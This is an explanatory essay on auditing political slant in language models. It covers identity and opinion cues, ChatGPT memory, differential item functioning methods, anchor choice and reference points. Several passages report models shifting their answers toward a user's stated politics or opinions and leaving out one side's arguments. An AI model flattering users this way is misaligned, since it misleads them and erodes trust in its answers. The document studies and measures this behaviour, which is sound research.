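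With both an identity and an opinion in the prompt, the models moved by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points obtained by adding the separate effects. Part of that gap may exist because answers cannot move past the end of the scale. When the identity and the opinion conflicted, the identity sometimes had the larger effect. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had just expressed a left-leaning opinion.

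Users may find it harder to notice when a model accommodates their identity. The judges found that 9% of baseline responses left out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 28% when the user gave an opinion and 20% when the prompt contained only an identity. Fu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the news items and opinions, and the identities in their prompts were summaries of whole political groups, so a passing remark could have quite different effects.

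Non-political characteristics matter much less than a user's ideology. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. After allowing for the other factors, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variance, depending on the model. No other characteristic explained more than 2%. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

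Vocabulary can also signal the asker's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of pairs, while three closed models did so in 4.2%. An auditor who treats such pairs as ordinary paraphrases is therefore also varying the asker's apparent politics.

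In these tests, loaded terms and premises from the side that liberal biographies also favoured moved the answers by 0.74 points compared with neutral survey questions, while those from the opposing side moved them by only 0.23, so models do not always accommodate conservatives more.

The most natural of these experiments is in Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Timoneda fixed the design and analysis plan before collecting the data. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, a scripted user revealed an opinion over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

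GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. These shifts, 1.6 points up and 2.0 down, are far more symmetric than a ratio of eight. This is one model on one topic, but it suggests that the extreme asymmetry may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

The other systems usually declined to take a position on abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of those to everyone else. Gemma 4 declined all 900 times. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's taste, so these systems' restraint on abortion is specific to the topic.

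### ChatGPT with memory on and off

Scripted users show what a model can do, but not how much its answers vary between real people. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton designed its field audit of November 2026 to measure this variation. Its 160 participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times from the participant's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. With memory on, the model could draw on the participant's earlier conversations.

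The repeats make this a good design, because ChatGPT gives different answers even to identical requests. Suppose the slant ratings of its answers to one question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two answers will then differ by 1.1 points on average, even if memory has no effect. An auditor with only one answer per setting could mistake that gap for personalisation.

The project removed this noise by subtracting the gap between identical requests. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory on and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings with memory off, the effect is

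$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j}|P_i-T_j| \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(|P_1-P_2|+|T_1-T_2|\Big)$$

On average, this is zero if memory makes no difference. The project's summary mentions only the memory-off pair as the baseline, although its diagram uses pairs from the same setting. If the baseline is only the memory-off pair, memory would also appear to have an effect when it made answers more erratic without changing their average.

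Two AI judges rated all four answers to a question together, in random order and without being told which ones used memory. The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between answers to identical requests, or about 0.1 points on a scale from -3 to +3. This figure is unsigned, so it shows that memory changed the slant but not in which direction. A separate signed measure showed that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

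*Poli-Bias* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a test of how models discuss international conflicts with users of different nationalities. It classifies each pair of answers by whether they shift towards the user's country, shift away from it, differ in no particular direction, or do not differ. An unsigned gap combines the first three categories.

Both of the Princeton effects are small. Memory moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party by a little over 1% of the judges' scale, whereas telling GPT-5 that the asker was a conservative Republican moved its PCT score by 1.5 points, or almost 40% of the scale from -2 to +2. The questions and prompts were very different, so the comparison is rough, but an experiment with explicit labels is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect on a typical user.

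Individual answers can still change a lot. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated -3. The Algorithms+Elections Project chose this example as an illustration. The audit's only two outright recommendations came with memory on. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the project that Nieman Lab quoted.

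Turning memory off does not make the user anonymous, because the model often still has access to a name, an approximate location and usage data. The audit therefore measures the effect of memory, not of personalisation as a whole. The results are also preliminary. Princeton republished the Algorithms+Elections Project's post on November 18 with the same figures and the same warning that they might change as the team refined its methods and data.

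### Reporting the lean for a mix of askers

If accommodation moves Democrats' answers to the left and Republicans' answers equally far to the right, the average over an evenly divided group of users does not change, so an audit that reports only that average would miss the accommodation. Suppose that model C scores -2 whoever is asking, while model D scores -8 for left-leaning askers and +4 for right-leaning ones. With equal numbers of each, both models average -2. If 70% of askers lean left, C still averages -2 but D averages -4.4.

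An auditor can describe both models with two numbers. If $w_a$ is the share of askers of type $a$, and $L_a$ is the model's slant for that type, the overall lean and the spread around it are

$$\bar{L}=\sum_a w_a L_a \qquad\qquad S=\sqrt{\sum_a w_a\,(L_a-\bar{L})^2}$$

With equal numbers of each type, the spread is 0 for C and 6 for D.

The mix of askers can considerably change the result of a real audit. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, answers were closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions with no stated asker, 89% with a progressive asker and 28% with a conservative one (each figure is the midpoint of the reported range). With an audience split evenly between the two stated identities, answers would be closer to Democrats on about 59% of questions, which is still a left lean but a much weaker one than with no stated asker.

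Outside auditors rarely know who a chatbot's users are, so any mix of user types they choose is partly an assumption. As with topics, publishing the slant for each type lets readers apply their own weights. The auditor should also ask every type the same questions and word each identity in several ways. Otherwise, the effect of one wording could be mistaken for the effect of the identity. Some of the measured spread between types will be noise, which the auditor can estimate by repeating identical requests, as the Princeton team did.

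Audits should also report the share of refusals for each type of asker. Timoneda notes that if the auditor scores refusals as 5 on the abortion scale, the same average of 5 could come from a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, or one that agrees with each user. The average can also stay the same when a model's behavior changes between versions. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals, and the average position stayed flat.

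## Finding questions that behave differently for different respondents

A model with an average slant of -2 might lean slightly left on every topic, or far left on only a few. Educational testers face a similar problem when they want to know whether particular questions are responsible for a difference in results between two groups of students. They compare students from each group who have the same overall score, one question at a time. If the groups still perform differently on a question, that question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF).

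*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives an example from a biology test for admission to medical school in the Czech Republic. Among 1,407 applicants, men and women with the same total score had different chances of correctly answering a question about childhood diseases. A difference between the sexes in overall biology ability could not explain this, because the comparison matched applicants by total score.

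### DIF, real differences and unfairness

In a political questionnaire, a respondent's overall position takes the place of ability, and agreeing with a statement takes the place of a correct answer. Two groups can agree with a statement at different rates without any differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that 30% of left-leaning people and 60% of right-leaning people agree with a statement, whichever country they live in. If country A's sample has 50 left-leaning and 150 right-leaning people, and country B's has 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning people, 52.5% agree in A and 37.5% in B. That 15-point gap is a real difference of opinion, which testers call *impact*, and it disappears once the analyst compares people with the same overall position.

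DIF does not prove that a question is unfair either, as Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning*. If future doctors ought to know about childhood diseases, the Czech question can stay in the test. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school test questions. Many of the words they linked to DIF came from minor subjects the test was supposed to cover. In a political audit, a flagged question might contain a loaded phrase or a bad translation, or it might concern a topic on which the model really leans differently.

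### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The best-known test for DIF comes from biostatistics, where Mantel and Haenszel introduced it in 1959. Holland and Thayer adapted it to testing in the 1980s. The analyst sorts respondents into strata by total score, compares the groups within each stratum, and combines the results. The group under investigation is called the *focal* group, and the other is called the *reference* group.

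Suppose 400 people answer a political questionnaire, and the analyst divides them into a more left-wing and a more right-wing stratum. Their answers to one statement are as follows.

| Stratum | Reference: agree | Reference: disagree | Focal: agree | Focal: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More left-wing | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| More right-wing | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

In stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers in the reference group who agree and disagree, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for the focal group, and $N_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

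$$\alpha_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

The left-wing stratum contributes 40 × 80/200 = 16 to the numerator and 60 × 20/200 = 6 to the denominator. The right-wing stratum contributes 17.5 and 7.5. The ratio is therefore 33.5/13.5, or about 2.48, so the odds of agreeing are about two and a half times as high in the reference group as among focal respondents with a similar overall position. A ratio of 1 would indicate no DIF.

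The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale centred on zero:

$$\Delta_{\text{MH}} = -2.35 \ln(\alpha_{\text{MH}})$$

This gives about -2.1. A negative value means that the focal group agrees with the statement less often, whichever side the statement favours. By convention, an absolute value below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large.

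Under the full ETS rule, which Maeda and Lu set out, delta must also be significantly greater than 1 in absolute value to count as large. The 95% interval here runs from about -3.1 to -1.1, so the statement just qualifies. With 100 respondents divided in the same proportions, delta would still be -2.1, but the interval would be twice as wide and the statement would no longer count as large.

### When the gap changes direction

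In the example, the focal group agrees less often in both strata, which is *uniform* DIF. In *non-uniform* DIF, the gap between the groups depends on the respondents' position and can even change direction. Suppose the two groups swap answers in the right-wing stratum, so that the reference group splits 50 to 50 and the focal group 70 to 30. Both sums in the formula are then 23.5, the common odds ratio is exactly 1, and delta is zero. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure detects no DIF even though the groups differ by 20 percentage points in each stratum.

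Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The analyst models the log odds of agreeing as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\theta G$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's overall position and $G$ is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF. A nonzero $\beta_3$ means that the gap changes with position. In the swapped example, coding the left-wing stratum as 0 and the right-wing one as 1 makes $\beta_3$ about 1.8, more than four standard errors from zero.

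Both methods usually take the total score as given and count every question equally in it. *Item response theory* (IRT) instead estimates the respondents' positions and the questions' properties together. In a common version, the log odds of agreeing are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_j\theta + d_j$$

where $a_j$, the discrimination of question $j$, measures how sharply it separates left-wing from right-wing respondents, and $d_j$ measures how readily people agree with it. A question that barely separates left from right then has little effect on where respondents are placed. To test for DIF, the analyst lets $d_j$ or $a_j$ differ between groups and checks whether the fit improves. A difference in $d_j$ alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in $a_j$ is non-uniform.

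### Choosing the anchors

All of these methods need some questions that work the same way for both groups, so that the analyst can tell which respondents hold the same position. These questions are called *anchor items*. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure uses the total score instead of explicit anchors, so it implicitly assumes that all the other questions are free of DIF, as *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out.

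A matching correction to every question can cancel any shift of the whole focal group, so the responses alone cannot identify the anchors. Polls alone cannot determine the level of public opinion for the same reason. Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with anchors using five questions of equal discrimination. The table gives their numbers in log odds, and its last row applies the sum-to-zero rule that pollsters use.

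| Assumption | Questions 1 to 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Change in the focal group's average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 to 3 are anchors | 0 each | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Question 5 is the anchor | -0.8 each | -0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| DIF sums to zero | -0.28 each | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. If the first row is correct, an analyst who uses question 5 as the anchor will find DIF in three good questions and none in the worst one. Only comparisons between questions hold regardless of which row is correct. The difference between questions 4 and 5, for instance, is 0.2 in every row.

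When analysts do not know which questions to trust, they often use *purification*. They test every question, remove the flagged ones from the matching score, recalculate it and test again until the list of flagged questions stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that this final list may still be wrong. Another approach chooses the solution with the smallest sum of absolute DIF values. In this example, that means setting the median question's DIF to zero, which gives the first row. Both approaches work best when only a minority of questions have DIF.

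### How large is large?

With enough respondents, almost any question will show statistically significant DIF, so analysts also need to measure how large it is. A delta of -1 means that if half of the reference group agrees, about 40% of matched focal respondents do. A delta of -1.5 lowers that to about 35%, and the -2.1 in the example lowers it to about 29%.

Other methods measure size differently, and their conventional cut-offs often give different classifications. Cichrová and colleagues tested them on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,008 scenarios. For questions with uniform DIF, delta's cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 classified 59% of cases correctly. A popular measure for logistic regression, the increase in a statistic called $R^2$, classified only 27% correctly with its usual cut-offs of 0.035 and 0.07, and it classed many large effects as negligible. Lowering the cut-offs to 0.010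 and 0.021 raised its accuracy to 63%. Cichrová and colleagues kept delta's cut-offs but also recommend higher ones for SIBTEST, another widely used method, which tended to exaggerate smaller effects.

The choice of measure and cut-offs can change how a question is classified. In a health survey of 180,553 adolescents, 15-year-olds were more likely to report sleeping difficulties than 11-year-olds with the same overall score (83% against 70% at an average score). This difference is large by delta (1.66), negligible by the old $R^2$ cut-offs, and moderate by the new ones.

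Even the better measures misclassified more than a third of the simulated cases, so an auditor should treat deltas of 1.4 and 1.6 as nearly the same. Small samples also produced false alarms. With 200 or fewer respondents per group, about 4% of questions without DIF showed a statistically significant effect that was labelled large.

### Comparing models with people

An auditor can use differential item functioning (DIF) to check whether a questionnaire written for people works the same way for models. *Position* argues that researchers must test this before interpreting a model's score as they would a person's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that such questionnaires often work differently for models. On a personality questionnaire, three models tended to agree with statements describing a trait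 and also with those describing its opposite, by up to 1.5 scale points.

Differential item functioning (DIF) can distinguish a habit of agreeing from a political lean. Suppose a questionnaire has 30 statements where agreeing is right-wing and 30 where it is left-wing, and a model agrees with all 60. Its overall score is in the centre, so the auditor compares it with moderates. The model will look more right-wing than they do on the first 30 statements and more left-wing on the rest. A model with a real lean on some topics should differ from moderates on those topics however the statements are worded.

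### Comparing families of models

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to a non-political test of how reliably 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models refused 398 harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then checked whether the two developers' models in the same band still differed on particular requests. The usual significance tests are unreliable with only about 11 models per band, so the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets without differential item functioning (DIF) to see how large a difference chance could produce.

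The procedure flagged a handful of requests, but most of the flags disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched the models on narrower scores, such as one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and another for direct harmful requests. The overall score had combined several tendencies, so models with the same score were not really alike.

Political audits can easily run into the same problem. Suppose one family of models is left-wing on economics and right-wing on social issues, and another is the reverse, but both average zero. If an auditor matched the models on overall score, nearly every question would be flagged. Matching them on separate economic and social scores would remove most of the flags, because the auditor would treat the families as holding different positions on each axis, but the families would still disagree just as much. Stewart and colleagues likewise note that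 the disappearance of flags in their own result does not rule out real differences between developers in particular areas.

### Comparing languages

DIF can also show whether translation changes a question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares English versions of two benchmarks with their translations. About 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered 250 maths problems from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven. The two groups compared are the same models answering in English and in a translation.

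The researchers used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors, and tested the rest. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that an average of 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items were significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the figures were 63% for MGSM and 69% for MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer to a flagged question typically changed by about 38 percentage points.

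These percentages leave out the anchor problems. In MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested problems is about 90 problems, or 36% of all 250. The researchers chose the most stable problems as anchors, so the tested problems were more likely than average to show DIF.

Both benchmarks test ability and have correct answers, so the percentages cannot be applied to political statements. But the study shows that a shift between languages can come from particular questions rather than from the language as a whole. The same could be true of the shifts that Debevc and colleagues found on the Political Compass Test. If five badly translated statements caused most of a shift, the auditor could fix them. If the answers to all 62 statements shifted slightly, the model probably answers differently in that language, or the translator's style affected the whole test.

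Questionnaires about attitudes show a similar pattern. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. Language mainly affected a subset of the questions, and its effects varied between models. The researchers did not match the models on overall position, so this was not a standard DIF test. The models also gave no valid answer to 17% of the English items, compared with 9% of the Chinese ones, so an auditor who drops missing answers could be comparing different sets of questions in the two languages.

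### An item-response study of ideology

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied item response theory to political slant. They wrote 105 statements on subjects such as taxation, abortion, gun control and immigration. They trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, which gave them six models including the two originals. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words, and another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or a refusal to take a position.

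Wachter and colleagues first estimated how likely a model was to avoid each statement, and then estimated the political lean of the remaining answers. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%. The retrained versions did so between 0.4% and 12.6% of the time. When the original models did answer, their scores fell between those of their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested.

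Separating refusals from lean is useful because a questionnaire that forces an answer would hide how rarely GPT-3.5 takes a position when it is free not to. But the evidence for political balance is weaker. Only about 820 of GPT-3.5's 11,025 responses took a position, and these may have concerned the less controversial statements. A score between those of two deliberately biased models could also be well to the left or right of centre.

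Wachter and colleagues mention detection of differential item functioning (DIF) as an advantage of item response theory but do not report a DIF test. Such a test could have shown whether particular statements worked differently for the GPT and Llama models. With only three models in each family, it would have provided little evidence about the families in general.

### Why repeated runs are not respondents

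Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a sample should have at least five respondents per question. Six models with 105 runs each give 630 responses per statement, which meets the required 525 only if each run counts as a separate respondent. Repeated runs of one model are much more alike than different people are. Shao and colleagues found that models gave very similar answers when tested repeatedly and could be identified from their answers.

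If two runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.9, the design effect implies that 630 runs provide about as much information about models in general as seven independent respondents. Even seven is an overestimate, because four of the six models were retrained copies of the other two.

Repeated runs can still show that two specific models differ on a question. If the reference group in the Mantel-Haenszel example were 200 runs of one model and the focal group 200 runs of another, the result would be good evidence about those two models for that wording of the question. It would not show that the developers' other models differ in the same way.

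Using more models only partly solves the problem, because models often resemble each other. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that answers from 37 models used as stand-ins for survey respondents varied too little and were too similar across models. An auditor who wants to compare models with people therefore needs real human answers, because simulated respondents may share the audited model's peculiarities.

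### From flagged topics to the average

With few models, an auditor can look for DIF in topic scores instead of single answers. The house-effect equation for audits needs one more term:

$$y_{mk} = \theta_k + \delta_m + \lambda_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

The new term, $\lambda_{mk}$, is model $m$'s extra lean on topic $k$, beyond what the topic's shared score $\theta_k$ and the model's house effect $\delta_m$ predict. Suppose the models average -4 overall and +1 on policing. One model averages -2 overall, 2 points to the right of the group, so its expected score on policing is +3. If it scores +9, its extra lean is +6.

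The auditor needs several paraphrases to tell that extra lean from noise. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 between paraphrases and 4 between runs, ten paraphrases with one run each give a standard error of about 2.3. The extra lean is then 2.6 standard errors from zero, which looks convincing for a single topic, but an auditor who checks 20 topics has about a 16% chance of seeing at least one result that extreme from noise alone. About 14 paraphrases would meet a stricter threshold that accounts for all 20 tests.

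With this calculation, the auditor would flag only the topics on which the model differs from comparable respondents. A list of topic scores cannot isolate these topics, since a model may score far left on a topic simply because almost everyone does, as with the Washington Post's question about conquering territory. The auditor would not flag that question, because the shared part of the score is in $\theta_k$.

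The same subtraction can hide a widespread skew. Suppose a model would answer like its comparison group on all 20 topics, but something in its training shifts its answers 10 points to the left on some of them. The table shows what the auditor would see after matching on the overall average.

| Topics pushed left | Change in overall average | Apparent lean on pushed topics | Apparent lean on the other topics |
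|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | -2 | -8 | +2 |
| 16 of 20 | -8 | -2 | +8 |
| All 20 | -10 | 0 | None left |

When four topics are skewed, purification removes them from the matching score and recovers their true lean of -10. When 16 are skewed, it removes the four unaffected topics instead, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model answers normally on 16 topics but leans 10 points to the right on four. When all 20 are skewed, nothing looks unusual, just as comparing pollsters cannot reveal a bias they all share. The auditor can avoid the second mistake only with independent reasons to trust some topics as anchors.

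When only a few topics are skewed, the overall average is misleading on its own, and DIF can show which topics are behind it. In the first row, the overall change of -2 comes entirely from four topics. "The model leans 10 points left on abortion, guns, immigration and climate" is more useful to a developer or a customer than "the model leans 2 points left", and suggests a different remedy.

A flag on one question usually matters much less. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, the focal group's rate of agreement was 20 percentage points lower in each stratum. If agreeing counts as +1 and disagreeing as -1, that lowers the group's score on the statement by 0.4. The average over a 62-statement questionnaire then changes by less than 0.01, even though the DIF is large by the usual standards. Ten such statements skewed the same way would change the average by about 0.06, but if five were skewed each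 way, the average would stay the same.

Auditors should not delete flagged questions automatically. If the cause is a bad translation or a loaded phrase, the auditor should correct the wording and ask again. But if the model leans further left on abortion than its other answers suggest, deleting the abortion questions would remove part of the slant the audit was meant to measure.

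## What counts as zero

Slant is a distance from a reference point, so if an auditor moves that reference 3 points to the right, every model's slant shifts 3 points to the left. More topics, paraphrases and runs make a model's average score more precise but don't change where zero is.

Suppose a model answers questions on four topics, scored from -10 (most left-wing) to +10 (most right-wing). The table compares the model's scores with three possible zeros: the midpoint of the scale, the average voter's answers to the same questions, and the point halfway between the two main parties.

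| Topic | Model | Midpoint | Average voter | Halfway between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | -4 | 0 | -6 | -2 |
| Taxes | -3 | 0 | -5 | +1 |
| Immigration | -1 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Policing | +4 | 0 | -1 | +2 |
| Average | -1 | 0 | -3 | +1 |
| Model's slant | | -1 | +2 | -2 |

The model is left of both the midpoint and the parties' halfway point, but right of the average voter. If its average score has a standard error of 0.5, all three slants are at least two standard errors from zero. Collecting 100 times as many independent answers would reduce the standard error to 0.05, but the direction of the slant would still depend on which reference point counts as zero.

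A reference point from a survey also has sampling error. If the average voter's score has a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the slant rises from 0.5 to the square root of 0.25 + 0.09, or about 0.58. A bigger survey would reduce the sampling error, but it would not help the auditor decide whether the average voter is the right comparison.

Zero could also be the average of all models, which changes with the models the auditor includes, or equal treatment of matching requests from the two sides.

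### The midpoint of a questionnaire

The midpoint is the easiest zero because it comes with the questionnaire. Using it assumes that the statements are balanced, so that a politically neutral respondent would score in the middle. But a respondent's score depends on how the writers phrased the statements. Someone who wants a modest rise in the minimum wage will agree with a statement that it should go up, which counts as left-wing, and disagree with a statement that it should double, which counts as right-wing.

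The Political Compass Test (PCT) shows how arbitrary a midpoint can be. In their reconstruction of its scoring, Debevc and colleagues found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies by multinationals, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on an average economic statement, but the social score by only 0.47 on an average social one. Changing three economic answers this way can therefore move a respondent by more than 3 points on a scale from -10 to +10.

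Random guessing averages out at the centre, (0, 0). A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", also scores zero on the economic axis, because agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic statements and right-wing on the other nine. The social statements are split 31 to 12, so the same model shifts on the social axis by the surplus of 19 statements multiplied by half of 0.47, or about 4.5 points. This is close to the position of (0, +4.36) that Debevc and colleagues report.

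They describe this as a strong authoritarian bias, but the direction is doubtful. Törnberg and Schimmel found that agreement counts as right-wing more often than left-wing on the PCT, so a model that disagrees with everything should land on the libertarian side. An auditor could settle this by submitting one set of answers to the test's website. Whichever direction is correct, a model that ignores the statements can score more than 4 points from the centre.

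Debevc and colleagues remove this error by asking every question in four versions. One keeps the original order, one reverses the answer labels, one reverses the letters or numbers that identify the answers, and one reverses both. A model that always picks the first option answers "strongly disagree" in half of the versions and "strongly agree" in the other half, so its average score is zero. A preference for the letter A cancels in the same way. A habit of agreeing does not cancel, because the model would choose "agree" wherever it appeared.

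The reversal makes a score far from zero more credible but a score near zero harder to interpret, because models that ignore the content also end up near zero. Debevc and colleagues therefore also measured *directional agreement*, the share of statements on which a model's most likely answer points to the libertarian left. They chose that direction in advance because earlier studies had found that models leaned that way. A model that ignores the statements scores 50%. On the social axis, they averaged the 31 statements and the 12 separately, so that a model with one fixed answer would also score 50%.

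The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50% on both axes, while Gemma 3 27B scored 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones. A model with an even mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions would also score 50%, so this result alone does not show that Gemma 3 1B ignored the content. Stronger evidence is that political personas moved the larger models in different directions, while Gemma 3 1B stayed at 50% with every persona. Gemma 3 1B also chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of the statements, so its score did not come from mild answers.

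Asking a model to be a centrist can bring its PCT score closer to zero without balancing its opinions. With a centrist persona, Gemma 3 27B mostly took the same sides less strongly. It chose one of the two strongest answers on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%, but its directional agreement on them fell only from 71% to 64%. On social statements, its directional agreement hardly changed.

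### A second questionnaire

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the PCT with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They asked 11 models about 89 statements from the two sources. They used three wordings of each statement (the original, a paraphrase and a version that favoured the opposite side) and ten ways of asking for a response, which gave 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on each model and collected 88,110 responses.

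For the statements on each side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then combined the two results:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The result runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides, so its bias is zero. This is useful because some models agree with both sides. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone.

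Neither questionnaire placed any model clearly on the right, but the PCT showed a stronger left lean for GPT-3.5 and a stronger cultural lean for several others. The models' rankings on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.71 (Kendall's tau) on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so the questionnaires ordered roughly 8 pairs differently on economics and 11 on culture. A different midpoint would shift every model equally and leave the order unchanged. The questionnaires must therefore differ in more than where they place zero, although some of the reversals could be noise between models with similar scores.

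Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass Test (PCT) exaggerates the bias of some models. That conclusion treats the World Values Survey as the standard. The survey's questions are better documented and less loaded, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the midpoint of a well-designed question can still be far from what most people in a given country think. The study also tested old models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, so it is more useful as a comparison of questionnaires than as evidence about current chatbots.

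### Public opinion

An auditor can avoid the midpoint by comparing the model with people who answered the same questions. One method measures the distance between the two sets of answers. If $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or further left, the distance for a question with $K$ ordered options is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{public}}(k)\right|$$

This is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the public choose them. The table compares three models with this public.

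| Model's answers | Distance from the public | Difference in average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second option | 1.1 steps | -0.5 |
| Always the third option | 1.1 steps | +0.5 |
| Half second, half third | 0.6 steps | 0 |

The first two models lean in opposite directions but are equally far from the public. The third has no slant, but the distance is still 0.6 because the model never gives the strong answers that most people choose. An auditor who wants to measure slant therefore needs the signed difference in averages as well as the distance.

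A model can also look slanted because it always gives the most popular answer. If 55% of people choose the left-wing answer to a yes-or-no question and 45% choose the right-wing one, public opinion averages -0.1 on a scale from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that gives the majority's answer every time scores -1. It would agree perfectly with the majority's choice but show a large left slant when compared with the average.

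Referendums provide a direct record of majority opinion. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of them (97.9%), and Grok matched it in 29 (60.4%). Grok voted No on almost all the proposals, progressive or conservative, so its lower figure does not show a lean to either side.

Which public to measure against is also a political choice. An auditor has to decide which country to use, whether to count all adults or only voters, and how recent the survey must be. A model that keeps giving the same answers could start to count as slanted because public opinion moved. Even a perfect survey shows only what people think. If 80% of a country supports a policy, an answer that gives 80% of its space to the arguments in favour may represent the public well, but few opponents would call it neutral.

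### Legislators and parties

Models can also be compared with politicians, whose votes are on record. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models on the same scale as 1,327 members of the US Congress using W-NOMINATE, a method that puts people who often vote alike close together and people who seldom do further apart. The method does not require anyone to judge which side each bill favours, but the scale depends on which bills reached a vote and who voted on them.

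The models' voting records looked moderate beside those of legislators, but the same models looked strongly liberal in the voter survey. Part of the explanation may be that legislators are unusually consistent. If each answer counts as +1 or -1 and the average is $m$, the variance of the answers is

$$1 - m^2$$

Variance ranges from 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side to 1 for one who splits evenly. In the voter survey, the models' average variance was 0.60, or about 82% of answers on one side. For strong partisans among the voters, it was 0.61, or about 81%. The typical member of Congress had a variance of 0.19, which means voting with the party about 95% of the time. A split of roughly 80 to 20 is therefore typical of a strongly partisan voter but would make a legislator look fairly independent.

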